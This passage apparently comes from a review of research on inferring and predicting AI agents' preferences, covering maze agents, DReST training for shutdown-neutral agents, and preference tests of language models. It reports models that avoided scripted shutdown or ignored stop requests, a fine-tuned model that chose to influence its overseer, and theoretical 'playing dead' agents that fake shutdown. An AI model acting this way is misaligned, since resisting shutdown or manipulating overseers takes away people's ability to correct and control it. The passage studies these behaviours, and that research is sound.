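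When there is no distractor, the effect of a completed stage has a simple form, which follows from the researchers' equations. Training on goal g changes the value of any object x by

$$\Delta v_x = \left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v_g\right) \frac{\phi_x^{\top} S S^{\top} \phi_g}{\phi_g^{\top} S S^{\top} \phi_g}$$

where v_g is the goal's value before the stage begins and φ is an object's list of features. The first factor is the distance that the goal's value still has to rise. The fraction measures how similar x is to the goal, on a scale where the goal's similarity to itself is 1. Similarity here means similarity to the networks, as inferred from their choices, and it gives crosses much more weight than diamonds.

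Brown and Young publish their fitted numbers, so we can work through the red diamond and the red cross. The table gives the values of two objects that each share one feature with the red cross, and the probability that, if an agent reaches one of the two, it is the blue cross.

| Training | Value of blue cross | Value of red ring | Probability of blue cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.57 | −1.34 | 87% |
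| Red diamond only | −1.71 | −0.52 | 23% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | −0.79 | −0.16 | 35% |

An agent trained only on the red cross should follow the shape. If it trained on the red diamond first, the red cross starts the second stage with a value of about −0.04 instead of −1.38. Its value then has only about half as far to rise, so the second stage changes the values of other objects less, and the agent should still follow the colour. The formula also explains why old goals persist. A blue diamond and a red cross have almost nothing in common, so training on the red cross lowers the blue diamond's value only from 1.43 to 1.17.

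Brown and Young scored the method's predictions by KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies and is zero for a perfect prediction. In one test, they fitted the 57 numbers to three quarters of the training histories and predicted the results for the rest. In two harder tests, they predicted the effects of kinds of training that the fit had not included, using one-stage training to predict two-stage training, and mazes without distractors to predict mazes with them.

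| Method | New training histories | Two stages, fitted on one | Distractors, fitted without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| The same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| The same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The method's error is at most half that of assuming equal probabilities for both unseen kinds of training. It loses accuracy when predicting two-stage training from one-stage training, but hardly any when allowing for distractors. Using only the last stage makes the predictions clearly worse, which confirms that early goals matter. Ignoring the order of the stages makes surprisingly little difference, so most of the success comes from knowing which goals an agent has trained on. Order does have an effect, but it explains only a small part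 of the variation.

The researchers report these tests as KL divergences and do not say how often the method predicted the right direction for unseen kinds of training. The version fitted to all the agents at once had a directional accuracy of 87.71 per cent when they counted episodes in which the agent reached neither object, and 79.03 per cent when they left those out. Both figures describe agents that the fit had already used, so accuracy for new kinds of training is likely to be somewhat lower.

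An agent's own choices are a better guide. When Brown and Young gave every agent its own score for every object, which takes 7,152 numbers, the error over all the data was 0.092, compared with 0.151 for latent policy gradients. Part of the difference is that latent policy gradients adds up separate values for colour and shape, so it can't represent an agent that likes red crosses in particular. Random seeds may also contribute, because the method gives the same prediction for any two agents with the same training, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed that such agents can differ.

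Brown and Young trained only one agent on each sequence of goals, so they could not measure that difference. They argue that the large number of related sequences serves a similar purpose. Their argument is reasonable for averages over many agents, such as the persistence of early goals, since one unusual seed would have little effect on them. It does not apply to results from a single agent, because another agent trained on a red diamond might not prefer red objects. Separately, the unseen kinds of training in these tests were new arrangements of the same 12 goals in the same mazes.

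### Why one study found colour and the other shape

Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced their agents' choices mainly to colour, while Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more. The results are easier to reconcile than they appear because the studies gave the agents different kinds of choices.

The most important difference is probably how the colours were encoded. On Ramanauskas and Şimşek's black backgrounds, a red line is invisible in the green channel, so an agent that relies on that channel can't follow the shape even if it has learned it. Brown and Young used black objects, so the floor of their mazes can't have been black. If it was white, a red cross and a blue cross would both have appeared as dark crosses in the green channel, and an agent could have recognised the shape while ignoring the colour. Neither study changed only the floor colour to test this. Ramanauskas and Şimşek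 did try a grey background, which makes lines visible in all three channels, and found that agents trained on a yellow line no longer responded differently to red and green lines.

The choice of shapes matters too. Brown and Young's average covers crosses, rings and plus signs, which their agents picked up easily, as well as diamonds, where the agents could favour colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek compared only a line and a gem. If Brown and Young had used only diamonds, they might have reported a preference for colour. The two studies also used different networks and image resolutions, with 128 by 128 pixels in the later study and 64 by 64 in the earlier one.

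Finally, preferences can vary with the random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek saw agents with identical training split between preferring colour and preferring shape, and Ritter and colleagues found large differences in shape bias between networks that differed only in their seed. Brown and Young's finding is an average over many agents with different training, so it can hold even if a fair number of those agents would have chosen differently with another seed. It gives a reasonable forecast for a new agent trained on a cross in similar mazes. We would have to measure the preference again for an agent trained on another object or in a game that draws its colours differently.

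## Agents trained to be neutral about shutdown

The maze agents acquired their preferences between unfamiliar objects as a by-product of learning to reach a goal. Another group of researchers trains agents to have no preference between running for a longer or shorter time, then tests whether the agents remain neutral in new environments. They want to build agents that won't resist when people shut them down.

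Suppose an agent in a gridworld has time to reach a coin worth 2, or a coin worth 4 if it first presses a button that delays shutdown. An agent that values only coins will always press the button, and a more capable one might try to stop people switching it off. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) propose training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent should prefer more coins among long runs, but have no preference between a long run and a short one, whatever coins they offer.

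The proposed agent has no preference between a short run and a long run with one coin, or between that short run and a long run with two coins. Of the two long runs, it prefers the one with two coins. An agent that was indifferent in the ordinary sense would have to be indifferent between the two long runs as well, so no single scale of value can represent the proposed agent's preferences.

### What it means to lack a preference

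Thornley and colleagues define an agent as preferring X to Y if it would reliably choose X. It lacks a preference if it chooses stochastically, sometimes picking X and sometimes Y by chance. On this definition, an agent that picks X 60 per cent of the time has no preference, although Brown and Young would give X a higher score than Y.

Under this definition, a greedy agent has a preference whenever its two action values differ, while an agent that chooses by softmax strictly speaking has none, however large the gap between them. Finding that an agent lacks a preference in this sense therefore doesn't show that its action gap is small.

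The researchers chose the definition mainly because they think an agent that chooses stochastically between run lengths is less likely to resist shutdown. In the gridworld the agent picks a definite length, but in the wider world resisting shutdown would only change the odds of a longer run, and would usually set back the agent's other aims. An agent that picked lengths at random and then sacrificed other aims to change the odds would be like a person who decides to flip a coin and then pays to bias it. Thornley and colleagues expect training to rid capable agents of such self-defeating behaviour.

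They also assume that a capable agent never chooses an option when one it prefers is available, and that resisting shutdown always means giving up something it cares about. They call the argument plausible but somewhat speculative. The gridworld test thus measures one kind of choice as evidence about another.

### A reward for varying the length

The training method is DReST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is one complete run. The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a row and earns less for a length it has already chosen often. In run number i, the reward for collecting a coin worth c is

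$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the highest coin total the agent could collect at the chosen length. Dividing by m gives the best short run and the best long run the same basic reward of 1.

One example is the gridworld with coins worth 2 and 4, two runs, λ = 0.9 and no discounting over time. An agent that does as well as possible earns 1 in the first run, whether that run is short or long. If it chooses the same length again, the exponent of λ is 1 − ½, so the second run earns 0.9^0.5 = 0.949 and the total is 1.949. If it switches, the exponent is 0 − ½, so the second run earns 0.9^−0.5 = 1.054 and the total is 2.054.

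The agent can't alternate between lengths, because the researchers hide which run it is in and what it chose before. It can only learn a probability p of pressing the button. The two runs then differ in length with probability 2p(1 − p), so the expected total is 1.949 + 0.105 × 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 2.001 at p = 0.5. The incentive to vary lengths grows with the number of runs. Over 32 runs, an agent that chose evenly at random would earn about 33, compared with about 16 for one that always chose the same length. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes expected reward chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each.

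An agent trained to be neutral about shutdown expects the same reward from both run lengths, so accurate action values would be equal. The researchers did not train agents that learn action values, because the standard methods for doing so can't learn a stochastic policy. In an actor-critic agent, the critic's estimates tend to oscillate because the reward depends on earlier runs that the agent can't see. The results therefore come from the agents' action probabilities and choices.

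### Measuring usefulness and neutrality

Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, where "available" means available at the length it has chosen. Neutrality is the Shannon entropy of its choice of length, a standard measure of unpredictability:

$$\text{neutrality} = -\sum_{l} \Pr(l)\,\log_2 \Pr(l)$$

When the agent can choose between two lengths, neutrality is 1 if it chooses them equally often, 0.72 if it splits its choices 80 to 20, 0.47 at 90 to 10, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

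An agent can score 1 for usefulness without collecting the most coins. In the example, an agent that presses the button half the time and then always takes the best coin collects 3 on average, while one that always presses it collects 4, and both have a usefulness of 1. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, but the usefulness score would not reflect that kind of loss.

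### Agents trained and tested in one gridworld

Thornley and colleagues began with REINFORCE, which directly adjusts action probabilities, here stored in a table. In their main gridworld, a run lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed the button, and the coins were worth 1, 2 and 3. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to each coin's value. By the end of training, the DReST agents averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, while the ordinary agents averaged 0.20 and 0.94. A neutrality of 0.20 corresponds to choosing one run length about 97 per cent of the time.

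The researchers also used eight other gridworlds but trained separate agents for each. The results show that the reward works in the gridworld where an agent trained, but they could not show that neutrality carries over to a new one, because the agent's table contains nothing learned there.

In another test, the researchers stopped dividing by m and varied the value of one coin from 0.01 to 100 while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the first coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. At a neutrality of 0.5, an agent chooses one length about eight times as often as the other, but it still lacks a preference by the choice-based definition.

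### Agents tested in unseen gridworlds

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests of whether neutrality carries over to new gridworlds. The researchers trained PPO and A2C agents on 976 gridworlds of up to five cells by five, made by reflecting and rotating 34 basic designs and shifting the smallest ones around the board. They then tested the agents on 200 other gridworlds, eight versions each of 25 different designs, so the agents had not trained on even a mirror image of a test gridworld. The results are averages over five seeds after 100 million steps.

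| Agent | Usefulness, training | Usefulness, unseen | Neutrality, training | Neutrality, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.845 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.839 | 0.769 |

Cullen and colleagues report that agents trained with DReST were more useful in unseen gridworlds than agents trained by the same algorithm with the ordinary coin reward. They put the gain at 11 per cent with PPO and 18 per cent with A2C (the averages in the table give about 17). They had not expected a gain, and suggest that choosing at random keeps agents from fitting the training gridworlds too closely.

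That may be right, but usefulness is measured relative to the run length the agent chooses. DReST agents often choose short runs, which may offer fewer chances to go wrong in an unfamiliar scene. Separate scores for short and long runs would help settle this. The researchers also tried 48 combinations of settings for PPO with DReST and only 18 for PPO with the ordinary reward, so better tuning could account for part of the gain.

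An average neutrality of 0.75 could result from quite different behaviour. The agents might have split their choices about 79 to 21 in every gridworld, or they might have chosen both lengths equally often in three quarters of the gridworlds and always chosen the same length in each of the others. Cullen and colleagues say the choice was stochastic in each environment, but the average alone doesn't show this.

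Another of their experiments shows how misleading a measurement in the training environment can be. They varied the number of training gridworlds and tested PPO agents after 20 million steps.

| Training gridworlds | Neutrality, training | Neutrality, unseen | Usefulness, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.846 | 0.524 | 0.510 |
| 272 | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.626 |
| 976 | 0.804 | 0.805 | 0.739 |

All three agents were about equally neutral in the training gridworlds, with the first slightly ahead, but in unseen gridworlds the first was by far the least neutral. A2C showed the same pattern, with neutrality in unseen gridworlds rising from 0.44 to 0.75 as variety increased.

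### From coins to human oversight

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. Each prompt described two coins and a button and offered five courses of action. The coins were worth between 1 and 25 in training and between 30 and 55 in the 1,000 test prompts. The researchers shuffled the order of the options in both sets. The model trained with DReST scored 1 for usefulness and 0.97 for neutrality. In one set of test results, it pressed the button and took the better coin 436 times, and took the smaller coin without pressing 564 times. The model trained with the ordinary reward pressed the button every time.

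They then gave the models 100 prompts about a human overseer. In the published example, an agent that leaves the overseer alone has a 90 per cent chance of early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10 per cent chance of late shutdown with 46. Influencing the overseer lowers the chance of early shutdown to 25 per cent, but the agent then gets only 8 coins with early shutdown and 30 with late. On average, the agent gets 24.5 coins if it influences the overseer and 23.5 otherwise. The ordinary model chose to influence the overseer 91 per cent of the time, and the DReST model 47 per cent.

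The reduction is large, but in theory a neutral agent should never choose to influence the overseer, because leaving the overseer alone brings more coins whether shutdown is early or late. With 100 prompts, 47 per cent is indistinguishable from random choice. The model may have learned to choose at random between two attractive options, and then done the same when one option was clearly better. Thornley and colleagues considered this possibility and argued that capable agents would avoid it. A model with three billion parameters may not be capable enough to meet their assumptions.

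Some held-out settings differed from training much more than others. The gridworlds had new layouts but the same objects, rules and range of sizes. In the coin prompts, little changed except the numbers. Only the overseer prompts offered a new kind of choice, with uncertain outcomes and a person to influence, and the agents' behaviour on them was furthest from what neutrality should produce.

### Shutdown requests in realistic tasks

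Cullen and colleagues want to test DReST next in environments such as Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that models carry out through a computer's command line. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including the DReST researchers Thornley and Ziakas, used a newer version of Terminal-Bench to test seven existing language models. The team cuts off a recording of a model at work partway through, inserts a request to stop and observes what the model does next. The model can check a digital signature to find out whether the request is genuine. Each model gave 3,000 responses in each of three settings.

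Overall, the models failed to comply with 0.8 per cent of requests on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers. For Qwen 3.8 27B, an openly available model, the figures were 0.9, 11.7 and 6.1 per cent. Its low rate on SWE-bench therefore predicted its rates elsewhere poorly. Comparisons between models were more consistent. Of the 20 pairs of models that differed on SWE-bench, 16 ranked in the same order on Terminal-Bench, though some of the differences were tiny.

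The signature check, an apparently minor feature of the test, could matter more than the task. When Biyani and colleagues removed it in a smaller set of runs, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen and from 0 to 23 per cent for Fable 5, a model from Anthropic. An unsigned request might be an attack, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the models preferred to keep running. The researchers also planted fake requests in files, where the models should have kept working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 out of 32, while Qwen stopped for none.

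Thorstad describes a similar sensitivity to wording in an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which a script was due to shut models down partway through a list of maths problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling the models to comply reduced the rate to 2 per cent or less for the two OpenAI models, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. These studies show how much the results of a shutdown test can depend on its setting. They don't test DReST, because they measure rates of behaviour in models that nobody is known to have trained for neutrality.

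### When small changes are safe

Two theoretical papers examine when shutdown behaviour should carry over to other environments. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) start with an environment in which every nearly optimal policy leads to shutdown, and ask whether this remains true after a small change. They represent shutdown as a state that the agent can't leave.

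To say what counts as small, they use a bisimulation distance. Two states are close if every action brings similar rewards in both and leads to similar next states:

$$d(s_1,s_2)=\max_a\left\{c_R\,|R(s_1,a)-R(s_2,a)|+c_T\,W_d\big(P(s_1,a),P(s_2,a)\big)\right\}$$

The weights c_R and c_T add up to 1. W_d is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability has to move to turn one set of next-state probabilities into the other. Because W_d depends on d itself, d takes in everything that can happen later. If c_R is 0.1 and c_T is 0.9, two states that differ only by 1 in an immediate reward are 0.1 apart. Two earlier states that lead to them with certainty, and are otherwise alike, are 0.09 apart.

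The distance between two environments is the largest distance from any state in either one to its nearest state in the other. States that are close together have similar optimal action values. For an optimal agent, a preference between two actions measured in one state can't reverse in another if the gap between the actions' values is more than twice the most an action's value can change between those states.

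Suppose every policy within ε of optimal is expected to reach shutdown within N steps. Gunter and colleagues prove that if the environment changes by a small enough amount, every policy within ε/2 of optimal is expected to reach shutdown within N + 1 steps. This holds only if the shutdown state is isolated, meaning that no other state closely resembles it.

In a counterexample called "playing dead", each action that used to lead to shutdown now leads to an imitation of it. There, the agent can take an action that earns a tiny reward, δ, and has probability δ of returning it to an ordinary state. As δ shrinks, the new environment becomes arbitrarily similar to the old one, but nearly optimal agents never shut down. Suppose δ is 0.001, the discount factor is 0.9 and the ordinary state is worth 10. The agent then stays in the imitation for 1,000 steps on average, and being there is worth about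 0.1, while real shutdown is worth nothing. In a 100-step test, the agent would not leave the imitation in about nine runs out of ten.

In the proven version, the change also makes real shutdown unreachable under any policy. If real shutdown remained available alongside the imitation, an optimal agent would still choose the imitation because its value is slightly higher, but a nearly optimal agent might choose either.

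Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees little about safety in practice. The permitted change may be too small to be useful, and an agent that resists for a while before shutting down still satisfies the definition. Any agent also satisfies it if the environment shuts the agent down by chance with probability 1/N at every step. The experimenter must also know what reward the agent is pursuing, so goal misgeneralisation remains a problem.

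For language models, which have a fixed policy and no known reward, Gunter and colleagues use a different measure that combines changes in what follows each action with changes in the model's internal representations of its inputs. They prove a limit on how much the probability of shutdown can fall for a change of a given size, but the limit loosens quickly for systems that run for a long time. With one shutdown state and a system that typically takes about ten steps to reach it, a change of size 0.001 could lower the probability by at most 0.11. At about 100 steps, the limit exceeds 1, so it no longer constrains the probability. The researchers also expect more capable models to represent testing and deployment more differently, which would weaken the guarantee further.

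### When training leaves the choice open

Gunter and colleagues assume that shutting down was the best course in the original environment. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider agents whose training never involved a choice about shutting down. They define the training-compatible goals as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, these include a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level.

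The agent may face a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and where none of the states it can reach appeared in training. Rewards for these states can take any values without affecting its behaviour in training, so swapping them between states leaves the goal compatible with training.

Suppose the agent can shut down or settle in one of three rooms, and its discount factor is 0.9. It collects the shutdown reward once but a room's reward at every step, so staying in a room is worth ten times the room's reward. If shutdown brings 50 and the rooms bring 1, 2 and 3, the agent shuts down, because the best room is worth only 30. If the 50 is swapped with any room's reward, the agent goes to that room instead. For every goal that favours shutdown, there are therefore three equally compatible goals that favour avoiding it. In general, with n suitable states to which the agent can keep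 returning, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown, which is at least 99 per cent when n is 99.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes the idea behind these results. The models represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself. Entering it closes off every other option, so only a very particular reward function makes it worthwhile. The paper also points out that even if agents avoid shutdown, a further argument is needed to show that they would disempower people.

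If Krakovna and Kramar are right, we can sometimes predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment without measuring its preferences. In those cases, a probe built from training scenes wouldn't improve the prediction, because every goal compatible with the agent's training produces the same behaviour in the new environment. This result does not contradict the stability theorem, which concerns small changes to an environment where shutdown was already the best option.

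The prediction depends on strong assumptions, most of which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must have learned a goal whose rewards are never negative, and it must discount the future only slightly. If every step carried a negative reward, as in many gridworlds, the agent could prefer to shut down. The new situation must also be completely cut off from the states the agent visited in training.

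The most doubtful assumption is that training picks one of the compatible goals at random. Brown and Young partly predicted their agents' choices between unfamiliar objects from the features those objects shared with earlier goals, which would not have worked if the agents had valued new objects at random. An agent's attitude to shutdown might similarly depend on what shutdown resembles. Thorstad raises a related objection to informal arguments that agents will resist shutdown. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and survival can serve one while conflicting with another.

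The theorem also doesn't cover ideal DReST agents, because it assumes that some reward function represents the agent's preferences, and none can represent these agents' preferences between runs of different lengths. But the underlying problem still applies, because agents that are neutral in the training gridworlds can behave in many different ways elsewhere, as the PPO agents trained on only 34 gridworlds showed.

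## Language-model agents choosing tasks and moves

The shutdown tests on language models recorded only what the models did, because there were no action values to read. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the only numbers it normally outputs are the probabilities of possible next tokens. Researchers can estimate something closer to an action value from the model's behaviour, or train a readout to find it in the network's internal activations. Machine-learning researchers usually call such a readout a probe, but it is unrelated to a probe environment. Researchers who use neither method count choices, as Cullen and colleagues did with the model they trained to be neutral about shutdown.

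### Values inferred from a model's own moves

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated values from behaviour and used readouts to find out what the model knew. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through a nine-by-nine grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At every step the model received the whole grid as text and could reason in writing before naming a direction. They collected 200 runs with 3,194 decisions, all in the same layout.

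A model can make a bad move because it represents its situation incorrectly, because it values the wrong outcomes, or because its choice doesn't follow from its representation and values. To separate these causes, Okcu and colleagues trained readouts to recover the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to find the cell values that best explained the model's moves, assuming it chose between neighbouring cells by softmax.

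The belief-action gap is the difference in expected value between the best available move and the move the model makes, based on the readouts of its situation. Suppose the readouts give an 80 per cent chance that the model is in a cell where going left is worth 1 and going right 0.2, and a 20 per cent chance that it is in a cell where these values are swapped. Left is worth 0.84 on average and right 0.36, so a model that goes right has a gap of 0.48. Knowing its position for certain would add another 0.16, which the researchers count separately.

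The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. If the model's position is certain, the fitted values make the best move about 1.6 times as probable as the chosen move at the first gap and about 1.3 times at the second. Reasoning seems to bring the model's moves closer to its fitted values.

But the values are poor estimates. They predicted only 29.2 per cent of moves from new cells without reasoning and 45.2 per cent with it, while random guessing among four directions would predict 25 per cent. If the values are wrong, the calculation shows a gap even when the model did exactly what it preferred. The researchers also fitted the values separately with and without reasoning, so some of the improvement may come from the fit.

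Okcu and colleagues do not give a single figure for how often the model had the right values but failed to act on them. The closest evidence comes from a separate experiment on a four-room grid. Values fitted to the model's own moves predicted 45.4 per cent of those moves in the test set, while values fitted the same way to a perfect planner's moves predicted 96 per cent of the planner's. The activations apparently contained enough information to rank the moves correctly, but the model's behaviour did not follow such a clear ranking. The 96 per cent may overstate how much the activations encoded, because a flexible fit can learn from the planner's moves which cells lie closer to the goal.

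The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and made it choose immediately. On 161 occasions, its preferred move changed from an optimal one to a worse one. In 66 of these (41 per cent), the model still correctly answered all six questions about its current situation, such as whether it had the key and whether a wall was on its left. In three other cases, it walked into a wall that it had correctly reported. As with the models Luo and colleagues tested, knowing what this model represented was not enough to predict its move.

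The interruptions also show that the measured preference depends heavily on when the experimenter takes the measurement. The model changed its favourite move six times on average before settling on one, typically about halfway through its reasoning. In the first tenth of the reasoning, it assigned a probability of only 0.35 to the move it eventually made. Even late in the reasoning, when the model already assigned its eventual move a probability of at least 0.95, adding one sentence that declared the runner-up correct switched its choice in 62.5 per cent of cases.

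### From free choices to forced ones

Asking a model to choose a whole task avoids having to estimate a value for every move. But a model can say it prefers a task without having to do it, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required 20 models from ten providers to do the task they chose. Each model named its choice on the first line of its answer and then began work. All three experiments had this requirement, so the results can't be used to tell whether the requirement changed the choices.

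One experiment let models choose between a short version of a task and a long version with twice as many items. When tedious and creative tasks were matched for length, models chose the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. The correlation with capability was clear among the nine models that always reason before answering (r = 0.83) and less certain among the nine that did not reason (r = 0.58, p = 0.10). An experimenter who tested only alphabetical sorting would therefore overestimate how often a capable model would choose the shorter of two creative tasks.

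Wang and colleagues also compared free and forced choices. They first asked each model to write 20 essays on anything it liked. Of the 400 essays, 84 per cent were contemplative in tone, and memory and attention were the most common themes. They then had a language model write questions that such essays might answer, and mixed 20 of these with 180 real questions from Quora, a question-and-answer website, for the forced choices. Nearly every model preferred the questions based on free writing to every other category, often by hundreds of Elo points.

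In this case free choices predicted forced ones, at least for the models as a group. All the models saw the same 20 questions, so the experiment didn't test whether a model's own essays predicted its choices. The favoured questions were also the only artificial ones. The researchers had them written in the casual style of real users, but the models may still have responded to some other difference between the artificial and real questions.

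The models' free writing did not predict well what they did with other kinds of freedom. They resembled one another in their writing, but not when they had free time, a computer terminal and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. The models also agreed less when choosing between professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark covering 44 occupations, than when choosing between questions. The median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.53 for sectors of the economy and 0.79 for categories of question.

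### Whether stated interests survive a price

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) tested whether a model's stated interests predicted its behaviour. They asked three of Anthropic's Claude models what they would like to talk about, 100 times for each of three phrasings, and identified the main themes in the answers. They then built a virtual environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters for the model to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's favourite themes, one had coding problems, one had repetitive tasks and one had criticism of the model.

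Before it began, the model toured all four rooms to see what they contained, and the contents changed rooms between sessions. In the first condition, the model could explore freely. In the second, once it had read four letters, entering a room cost coins from a budget of 200. The price was 20 coins for the favourite themes, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks and 2 for criticism. In the third, entering a room earned coins, with 2 for the favourite themes and 20 for criticism. Each model had ten sessions per condition, for a total of 90 across all models. The table shows the average number of letters read per session in the favourite-themes and criticism rooms.

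| Model | Room | Free | Entry costs coins | Entry earns coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Favourite themes | 4.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Opus 4 | Criticism | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | Favourite themes | 9.8 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Sonnet 4 | Criticism | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Favourite themes | about 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Criticism | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.8 |

When exploration was free, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 read most in the room that matched their stated interests, while Sonnet 3.7 read about equally in all four rooms. Once entry earned coins, only Opus 4 still read most in the room with its favourite themes, and by a small margin.

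Sonnet 4's choices may have reversed without its interests changing, because a payment for entering one room raises the value of going there, just as moving an object closer raised the value of walking towards it in the corridor. To work out how strongly a model preferred its favourite themes, we would need to know how much it valued a coin, but Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that the models had no stated reason to save or spend the coins.

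Practical failures also make the results harder to interpret. Sonnet 4 did not seem to understand that one payment allowed it to stay in a room and read several letters. Both Sonnet models got stuck in loops, partly because the software dropped older events from the record the models received. The researchers cut Sonnet 3.7's sessions from 20 minutes to 10 for this reason. In some sessions, the models went in and out of the room that paid the most, collecting coins without reading anything. The number of letters a model read therefore partly measures its competence, just as a maze agent's failure to reach an object can mean that it got lost.

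### How the form of the question affects the answer

A model's choice between the same options can depend on their order. Wang and colleagues randomized the order and estimated its effect separately from the model's preferences. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between work tasks, being listed first multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by 257, enough to outweigh most preferences about the tasks.

The position bias also changed direction between experiments. Mistral Large would pick the first of two equally attractive questions about 20 per cent of the time, but the first of two equally attractive work tasks about 98 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also leaned towards the second question and the first work task. Using the bias measured in one experiment to correct the results of the other would have made those results worse. On average, the bias was weaker in models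 that reason before they answer.

The range of permitted answers matters too. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared stated and revealed preferences in 24 models under different elicitation protocols, or ways of asking. To measure stated preferences, they asked which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, should take priority in a conflict, covering every pair of 16 values in five wordings. To measure revealed preferences, they gave the models 3,000 dilemmas, each a choice between two actions that served different values. In one, the model played an AI monitoring a clinical trial. The models chose between described actions without carrying them out, so this is a weaker kind of revealed preference than the one Wang and colleagues measured.

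The researchers then ranked the 16 values by the results of each test and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side in both tests. Unrelated rankings of 16 values would have a correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5 95% of the time, so this is no evidence of agreement. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the researchers let the model answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons and left those answers out of the ranking. It also rose for most other models.

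This is probably because a forced answer records slight and strong preferences in the same way. A neutral option removes the slight ones, much as a tolerance ignores action gaps too small to trust. But the resulting agreement covers only the comparisons where a model stated a preference, and 48 to 100 per cent of abstract answers were neutral, depending on the model.

When neutral answers were also allowed in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Some versions of Mistral-3-8B took a neutral position in almost every dilemma, which left too few decisions to rank 16 values reliably. The low correlation is weak evidence about whether the models would act on their stated values, because it comes from the small and possibly unusual set of dilemmas in which they still took a side. Mahajan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring neutrality explicitly rather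 than discarding it.

They also put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions and told it to follow that order in the dilemmas. This should have brought the two rankings closer together if the models had only lacked a clear statement of their priorities. Agreement between the rankings improved for a few models but got worse for many, including the Claude models.

### From fifteen choice tests to three games

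*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) examines whether preferences measured in simple choices predict behaviour towards another player. The researchers gave three models 15 choice tests, ten of them established in economics and psychology and five of their own. In most of these, the model chose how to divide money between itself and someone else or whether to give up money for an environmental benefit. The models then played three games with a scripted partner, and the prompt stated the rule the partner followed.

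In the public goods game, a contribution costs the player money but benefits the partner more. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose money if they contribute too little between them. In the common-pool game, the players draw on a resource they can exhaust. Games lasted one to five rounds, and each player received ten tokens per round.

To compare the tests with the games, Abels and colleagues described the results of both with the same utility function. Apart from a scaling constant, it is

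$$U = \theta_m(1-\theta_a)\,X + \theta_m\theta_a\,Y + \theta_{env}\,E - \theta_{eq}\,|X-Y|$$

where X is the model's money, Y the partner's and E the environmental result. The weights show how much the model cares about money, equality and the environment, and θ_a is the share of its concern for money that goes to the partner. For any candidate weights, the researchers could calculate the action value of every possible contribution. They then looked for the weights that best explained the choices, while also estimating how far the model planned ahead, repeated its last move or chose at random.

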